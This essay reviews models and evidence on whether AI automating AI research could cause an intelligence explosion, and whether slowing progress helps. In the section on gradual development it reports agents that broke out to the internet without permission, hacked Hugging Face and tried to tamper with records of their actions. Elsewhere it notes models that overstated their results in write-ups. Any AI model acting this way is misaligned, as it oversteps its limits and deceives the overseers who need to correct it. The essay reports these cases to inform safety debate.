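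### Tasks that still need people

Even with plenty of chips, a few tasks that only people can do could hold up the rest of the research, as in Tadepalli's model. Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to fields from cancer treatment to software design. In that model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks delay everything else.

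An explosion depends on how quickly the remaining human work shrinks. If people must still do a tenth of the work and nothing can make up for a delay in their part, unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times as fast. But if AI learned to do half of the remaining tasks every year, the maximum would rise to 20 times after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. Research could therefore keep speeding up even if people were always a bottleneck. Whether AI progress also kept accelerating would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

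Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model growth across several sectors of the economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which could then run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

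Researchers ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, the model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the equations, within six years. They also found that hard-to-automate tasks would not prevent this if AI took over tasks quickly enough.

The simulation begins after AI has taken over all software research, so it shows little about how long the last human tasks in that field might take to automate. It also includes gains from hardware and economic growth that a software intelligence explosion would not have. Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would delay progress.

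*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if AI can help with only part of the research, additional computing power for AI workers becomes less valuable as their number grows while the human staff stays the same size. That could slow progress, but it would also give the company a strong reason to automate the staff's remaining work.

A brain-like system that could learn any job would remove most of this bottleneck. It might still need people for physical work, such as installing chips and repairing equipment, until robots could do it. But software research needs little physical work from day to day.

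### Dividing the work

Trammell (2026) challenges the standard growth models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, based on a difference between production and research. A bakery that doubles its staff, ovens and ingredients can at least double its output of bread, because the new team can do exactly what the old one does. But a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

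The exponent λ in the growth equation already allows for duplicated effort, but it implies that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce becomes. Trammell thinks there must be a limit to this speedup, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over.

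The number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time can rise. Engineers with an accurate simulator of the factory could test many changes at once, and better software for coordinating AI agents lets more of them work on one project. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". The effective amount of research then depends on the smaller of this limit and the number of researchers available.

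The growth equation gives an idea of how fast this limit would have to rise. Take λ at 1 and β at 0.72, so that r is 1.39. Every doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers. Once they have reached the limit, the pace depends on how much each doubling of software quality raises it:

| Rise in the number who can usefully work at once | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% higher |
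| 80% | 9% higher |
| 65% | no change |
| 40% | 15% lower |

Progress accelerates in the top two rows and slows in the bottom one, although r is 1.39 throughout. Trammell concludes that past estimates of r are still informative because a value below 1 would rule out this kind of explosion, though a value above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy can start with all of the original's knowledge, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to raise the limit a lot at first. Progress could also come from making each researcher more intelligent instead of adding more. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels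 Bohr, who disagreed with him.

Nobody has measured when adding more AI agents stops helping. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as finding a cheaper way to train a small language model, and the same amount of time. The experiment would also show whether better coordination tools move that point.

If copies of a brain-like system kept learning, their different experiences could make them less alike, which might make them more useful as a team. Cheaper training could also shorten each round of research, although some steps would still have to happen in order. If Byrnes is right that the leap needs at most 30 person-years, a few dozen researchers would be enough, so a limit on how many can work together would hardly affect it. That limit would matter only later, if the new system began to improve itself with a huge workforce of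 its own.

### Learning from the world

Jeff Hawkins, whose theory inspired the Thousand Brains Project, argues against an intelligence explosion in the book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Hawkins describes intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, which a brain does by moving, sensing what happens and correcting its expectations. A new machine built on the same principles would know almost nothing until it had learned. Engineers could make it think much faster than a person and could copy what it had learned into other machines. But to learn a fact that nobody yet knew, it would have to investigate as a scientist does, and however fast it thought, it would still have to wait for physical work such as building a telescope.

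In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. Much of what a modern person can do relies on books, tools and institutions that earlier generations built, so a better brain alone would not achieve much. No individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to do it gradually. He also noted that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods, yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

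In a reply the following month, Yudkowsky agreed that people need a culture to learn from, but argued that the brain must matter a great deal too, since a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't become an engineer. He answered the comparison with science as he had answered Hanson, by pointing out that better methods don't change the scientists' brains.

LLMs have weakened Chollet's argument about culture. They begin with a large part of what civilisation has written down, and a company can run thousands of copies that work together, so an AI doesn't have to make progress in isolation. His argument that progress gets harder is stronger, but it doesn't show how much harder. Any judgement that science as a whole advances linearly depends on how one compares discoveries from different periods. In the chip industry, where progress is easier to measure, hardware capacity grew far faster than research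 effort.

Byrnes agrees with much of Hawkins's account of the neocortex but not with his conclusion about AI, because Byrnes expects developers to compress years of learning into a training run of a couple of weeks. A thousand robots running copies of the system could also collect 83 years of practical experience in a month. Developers would still need a way to combine that experience, which might be difficult if each robot had changed its own connections as it learned. Some questions would also take time to answer however many copies worked on them. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over five years would take five years, even if researchers ran a thousand trials at once.

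The strength of Hawkins's objection depends on what the system needs to learn. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test which changes to AI software speed up their own progress, while biology may require slower and more expensive experiments. The need for real-world experiments would therefore delay better AI much less than new medicines. An AI could become far better than people at programming and mathematics long before it learned how to stop ageing.

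Medical research also faces delays not caused by biology. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) includes a questionnaire about possible limits, including how long collaborators, committees and regulators take to agree, and how fast human scientists can check new findings and build on them.

LLMs face a more immediate shortage of data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, people will probably add text to the internet too slowly to keep AI improving at today's pace. Developers have responded by training models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. A brain-like system that learned from little data would avoid the shortage of text, but it could still lack facts, since even a perfect learner can't learn the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

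### Slow adoption

New technology takes time to change the world even when it works. This delay is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because owners had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

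A tool meant to warn hospitals when patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use. People often discover mistakes like this only by using a product, and such mistakes make organisations cautious, especially where lives are at stake.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence would give an AI as much power as others fear. They predict that AI won't do much better than teams of trained people using simple software at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. In a later essay, *Could AI Slow Science?*, they argue that AI could help scientists publish more papers without helping them understand more. If AI research has the same problem, a million AI researchers would waste much of their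 work.

But a software intelligence explosion could begin and continue without hospitals, factories or governments adopting AI. Only the companies that develop AI would have to use it, and it already writes most of their code. Slow adoption elsewhere could even make the explosion harder to notice, because the wider economy might look much the same while AI inside those companies improved quickly.

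Slow adoption would delay many of the effects of a superintelligence, some more than others. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In a case like this, slow adoption would delay the protection more than the threat.

A brain-like AGI might spread faster than earlier technologies, because it could learn a job much as a new employee does, without waiting for a company to reorganise around it. Licences, safety rules and the time needed to build things would still cause delays. But Byrnes expects its developers to reach superintelligence before they sell any products, in which case slow adoption could not delay it.

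## How much AI research AI already does

AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, but it is much less clear how far this speeds up their research. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI have published internal figures. Most of these show how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much that work improves the next model.

### Counting the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of approved code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent in January 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The true share may be higher, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code generated by ordinary software. But the figure counts a line of routine code the same as a line that makes training more efficient.

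A better measure of autonomy is how much work AI can finish without close supervision. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the progress may be smaller, though, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that delay the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours the company's researchers work with the hours their agents run. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps on a computer. In mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. An agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to the agents' total as one that succeeds. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but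 OpenAI had far more compute than in 2025, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

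### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizons don't depend on company records. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. That is about 7.5 doublings in two years, or one every 3.2 months. Chan and colleagues' latest estimate is similar, with a doubling time of about three months since 2024, compared with seven months before. Anthropic's estimate is about four months.

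METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could manage at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Forecasts from that point depend heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time horizon in mid-2028, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 3 years |
| 4 months | about 9 months |
| 7 months | about 5 weeks |

Chan and colleagues expect AI to handle tasks of several months by then, which would cover many AI research projects. But a system with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the 16-hour tasks, and success on test tasks doesn't guarantee success in a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the organization's work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

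### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At METR, Kwa (2026) estimated the real gain by supposing that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model,

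research per person = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code then makes each researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive.

Several corrections would lower this estimate. AI tends to write more lines for the same result, perhaps 1.8 times as many in a trial from early 2025. It also helps more with unimportant code than with code where a mistake would be serious. Together, these reduce the gain to a factor of about two. Researchers may also build tools they barely need because building them is now so easy. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

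The calculation also bears on whether tasks that AI can't do will slow down the rest. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, researchers who gave up coding entirely could double their other work and would need only twice as much code. The eightfold rise suggests that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, unless much of that code is useless.

People's own estimates tend to be higher. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate of four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median answer was that AI tripled people's speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, which may be because they remembered METR's earlier trial, in which programmers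 thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Repeating that trial has become difficult. Programmers were allowed to use AI only on randomly selected tasks, but METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the programmers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial now tends to underestimate the gain.

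### Whether AI progress has sped up

Researchers can also measure whether models are improving faster. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their conclusions. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

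The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, especially about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

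AI progress had already sped up once, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Evidently, a new training method can almost double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research. But METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the acceleration METR found came on top of this earlier one.

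The result surprised some experts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration counts as "dramatic" if AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company has said it may soon meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

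Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have multiplied research labour by perhaps ten. Part of AI progress comes from more training compute, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally to software research, and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further.

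Others get different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would need to be about five times as fast. It disputes an earlier claim by Anthropic that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40 times in all. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress depends on researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Each estimate also implies how much it would take to double the pace again, if the same relation held:

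| Estimate | Researcher speed-up for twice the progress | For four times the progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, with Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 12 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 25 |
| Cotra | 10 | 100 |
| Anthropic's earlier claim | 40 | 1,600 |

A high figure in the middle column means that researchers have become extraordinarily productive and that something else, probably compute for experiments, is already limiting their progress.

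### Doing the experiment and choosing the question

AI is best at research when someone else has set the goal. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so gains this large are unlikely in real training.

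Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

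Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The results show that models are improving at this kind of decision, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

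Two outside tests gave less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have thought of it.

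Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but both tests fit Anthropic's view that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment and is still much weaker at choosing goals.

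Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That probably describes most day-to-day research. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they measured to one invention, the Transformer, so an AI that handled only the routine work could miss the largest improvements. Anthropic accepts that more data and compute might never produce research judgement, and that progress might then require a replacement for the Transformer. A brain-like learning algorithm is one candidate.

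### What the mathematical proofs test

Byrnes thinks that learning by imitation is naturally limited to what people already know. Mathematics is the clearest test of this, because an AI can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as a comparison for the brain's missing algorithm.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. OpenAI also published an AI-generated method for multiplying integers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had believed possible. AI systems built on LLMs can therefore go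 beyond human knowledge, even on problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve.

Byrnes also makes the narrower claim that LLMs can't keep inventing new fields and building on them for years. The proofs are weaker evidence against this claim. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, and human experts have since read and understood it. Three days is too short to show whether an AI could create a new branch of mathematics, learn it thoroughly and then use it to create another.

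An AI working on a famous problem also skips some of the hardest parts of research. People have already decided that the problem is important and stated it exactly, and a computer can easily check a formal proof. Someone looking for a better learning algorithm must guess which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and a good result in a small test may not hold in a large one. This difference may help explain why AI could prove the Unique Games Conjecture in the same month that Epoch AI reported that AI did so poorly at inventing a training method. OpenAI may also have used a stronger model than the ones Epoch AI tested.

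### A sceptical review after one year

In November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed any of the things an intelligence explosion requires. As far as anyone outside AI companies can tell, two of the review's main claims still hold: no AI system has kept improving itself for long without people, and human researchers invented every major new AI architecture. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

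Two findings count against El Louadi's claim that progress shows no sign of accelerating. Epoch AI's index points to an acceleration in 2024, and METR found another after October 2025. The main graph in El Louadi's review could not have shown either one. El Louadi calculated its line of "observed" progress from the growth of training compute and a scaling law that predicts how much extra compute should help, so better software could not affect the line.

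The review also reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. Rising costs are evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but research effort can still have high returns when that happens, as it has in the chip industry. El Louadi's description of current models as "narrow" is also hard to defend now that they have proved theorems in several fields and write most of their developers' code.

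### How near AI is to sustaining its own acceleration

AI can do a large share of AI research without starting a self-sustaining loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI system from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An improver can upgrade a system ten times without getting any better at upgrading it. Self-improvement is recursive in the paper's sense only if the changes also make the improver better at finding further changes. A company could check this by giving its old and new improvers the same model and budget, then comparing the results. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the improver still includes people who set the research priorities.

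*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (July 2026), calls acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep AI progress speeding up without growth in human staff or training compute. A one-time productivity gain, however large, is not enough. In the growth equation, every doubling of software quality must raise effective labour by more than 65% if r is 1.39, and by more than 138% if r is 0.8. If AI had already made a company's researchers ten times as productive, but the next model helped them only a little more, the company would not meet this condition.

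Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, concluded in September 2026 that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably getting close. Two months later, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

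We can't yet tell from the evidence whether the speedup will compound. A doubled pace could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration or a temporary burst from the sudden arrival of a large AI workforce. Compute was also still growing, so nobody has seen how fast AI would improve on a fixed stock of chips. To distinguish a lasting acceleration from a burst, economists would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, but most of those figures are private.

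## Whether a slower pace would prevent a runaway

If someone could control how fast AI improves, a slower pace might prevent an intelligence explosion, make it less rapid, or give people a better chance of surviving it. Prevention is the easiest to establish in theory, because a limit that holds progress to its usual pace rules out an explosion by definition for as long as the limit lasts. But AI could still become superintelligent over a longer period, and progress could speed up again when the limit ended.

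### Slower spending in Solomonoff's model

A large cut in resources may buy only a modest delay. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a world where computing power per dollar doubles every four years if the number of computer scientists stays the same. People then spend a fixed sum every year on AI computer scientists. A larger research community makes computing cheaper faster, and cheaper computing buys more AI researchers. In the equations, growth becomes infinite at a date that depends on the spending:

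| Yearly spending on AI researchers | Years until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| Enough to match the human community in a year, at starting prices | 4.6 |
| A tenth as much | 11.1 |
| A hundredth as much | 21.5 |

Cutting spending by 99% makes the process take less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite, and wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations no longer apply. But he thought that at the middle level of spending, the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

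Ord gives a simpler version of the model, with the series that Yudkowsky used in 1996. In this version, computing speed doubles after two years, then after another year, then after another six months, and so on, and becomes infinite at year four.

### Why a minimum interval rules out infinite growth

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = c × Aᵖ, where p = 1 + λ − β

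and c is a constant. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is not the same as the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both are above 1 when λ is larger than β. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time.

The equation assumes that every small improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers or their AI systems must design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He compares the feedback loop to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

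Each turn of the loop adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many turns finish before then. This requires the turns to get shorter fast enough that their total time is finite. If they do, adding even one unit of capability per turn is enough. For example, turns of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on take two years in total. Turns of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also get shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so capability could not become infinite by any date, however much each turn added.

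Any minimum generation time, however short, therefore rules out infinite growth. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, so there may be a minimum even without regulation. But developers can also keep improving a finished model without training a new one. According to Ord, improvement loops range from seconds, when an AI redesigns the software around it, to decades, when engineers develop a new way of printing chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. A rule that set a minimum interval only between full training runs would not restrict those shorter loops.

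### What a speed limit still allows

Suppose that Solomonoff's doublings speed up as before, but no turn of the loop can take less than six months:

| Year | Computing speed with no minimum | With a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 5 | | 64 |
| 8 | | 4,096 |

The minimum interval keeps speed from becoming infinite at year 4, but speed still grows 1,024-fold in the five years after year 3, assuming each turn brings no more than a doubling. If later turns bring larger gains, growth can be faster than exponential even with a minimum interval. For example, if the first turn doubled capability, the second multiplied it by four, the third by eight and so on, ten turns would multiply it by 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion. A useful speed limit must therefore restrict the gain from each turn as well as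 the time between turns.

Even a limit on both doesn't cap the level that AI eventually reaches. If capability can at most double in each interval, the time to multiply it by some factor is the length of the interval times the number of doublings:

| Minimum time for a doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
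| 2 years | 20 years | 40 years |

A limit of one doubling every six months would still allow a thousandfold gain in five years. If better software raised ability as much as Greenblatt expects extra compute to, that gain could take AI from the level of the best human experts to far beyond them.

The limit could also look strict on one measure of intelligence but be lax on another. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. If a program went from a rating of 2,000 to 4,000, its rating would double, but its odds of beating a given opponent would rise 100,000-fold.

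Ord expects growth during an explosion to accelerate while the generation time falls, continue at a fast exponential rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and then level off as AI approaches some limit on its ability. That limit might be the best possible algorithm for the available chips, or a lack of knowledge that only experiments could supply. A slower pace would delay the levelling off but probably wouldn't change the level of ability at which it happened. Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. If automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, a decade of ordinary advances would arrive every year.

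A temporary limit would not remove the feedback either. If returns to research effort were above 1 when the limit ended, progress would start to accelerate. If developers had by then used up enough of the easier improvements to push returns below 1, lifting the limit might bring a burst of progress but not a lasting acceleration. AI would, however, already be much more capable than when the limit began. Gradual development is therefore more useful for gaining time than for ruling out an explosion, and its value depends on what people can learn in that time.

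### What people could learn from weaker systems

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the best-known version of the case for gradual development. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and in 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2 because of possible misuse. It now describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and favours "iterative deployment", in which it releases each system, watches how people use it and applies the lessons to the next. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting its history. The dispute over the history doesn't settle whether the strategy is sound. For that, three premises matter:

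1. Weaker systems fail in ways that people notice.
2. The lessons apply to stronger systems.
3. Overseers and institutions learn fast enough to keep up.

Recent events support the claim about visible failures. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents security tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were far from superintelligent, and people found out what they had done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed. As is supposed to happen in gradual development, the company paused access, designed new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action,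 and then restored limited access.

But the agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A more capable system might succeed, and then nobody would learn from its failure. Small steps in capability help because the first systems that try to hide their actions will probably do it badly, a stage that larger steps might skip. Ord gives this as one of the dangers of self-improvement, since bigger jumps between models leave society less chance to learn from AI of intermediate power.

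Brain-like AGI could be harder to learn from. If Byrnes is right that early versions will seem irrelevant, they may do too little to fail in instructive ways. A limit on the capabilities of leading LLMs wouldn't help, because the new system could stay far below that limit until shortly before it overtook those LLMs. Its developers would need to measure how fast it was improving and slow down while it still looked unimpressive.

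### Whether the lessons carry over

OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive for future systems". For example, its old tests missed the long-running model's new failures, but the company could build better tests once it had seen them. It would not have that opportunity if a failure gave the system lasting control of its own computers.

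The more a new AI system differs in kind from earlier ones, the less useful the lessons from those systems are. Developers usually test an LLM after most of its training is over. If a brain-like system kept learning while in use, it could pass every test in January and have different goals or abilities by June. Experience with LLMs might still help its overseers secure computers and investigate incidents, but would help them less in understanding how its motives could change. Developers could start gradual development over with the new system, keeping it weak at first and learning from it directly. They would then give up much of the commercial advantage of a better algorithm, and the approach would work only if the algorithm could be useful or at least informative while weak.

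Smaller steps reduce the total danger only if the risk of each step falls by more than its size. Suppose that going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a failure that people can't correct. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Taking 20 steps with a 2.5% risk each leaves the chance at about 60%. If experience gained between steps cut the risk to 1% each, the chance would rise to about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why waiting longer between releases achieves little if developers don't use the time to find and correct problems.

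Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome. They assume only that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Slow progress would have the same outcome if nobody learned how to make a superintelligence safe. But speed would matter a great deal if safety research could solve that problem in 20 years and not in two. The underlying disagreement is over whether studying weaker systems can solve it at all.

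### Whether people can keep up

Faster technological progress gives people less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. The effect would be the same if technology advanced at its usual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

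The strongest reason for a slower pace is that legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations work at human speed, and AI advisers can speed them up only so far. Some decisions also can't wait for a superintelligent adviser. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead. Chan and colleagues add that safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that started building them during an intelligence explosion would be too late.

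Extra time doesn't guarantee good decisions. Solomonoff noted that societies had usually had time to adjust to new technologies, but he thought they had used nuclear energy badly even after considering it for many years. People might also get worse at overseeing AI over time. If AI did nearly all the research, human staff would have fewer chances to find faults and would gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A company that took ten years to reach superintelligence but took its researchers off the work in the first year could understand its systems less well than one that took five years and kept its researchers involved.

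Slower AI progress would also delay medical treatments and other benefits, and some people would die who might otherwise have lived. A speed limit is worth this harm only if it makes a catastrophe substantially less likely.

### Thresholds and chain reactions

Small steps might not protect anyone if one of them crossed a hidden threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. Adding a little more uranium moves this factor smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, but the effect on the reaction is enormous:

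| Multiplication factor | Neutrons after 100 generations, per 1,000 at the start | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

The returns to research effort could also cross 1 without anyone noticing, because estimates of the returns are rough and Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth would continue to infinity.

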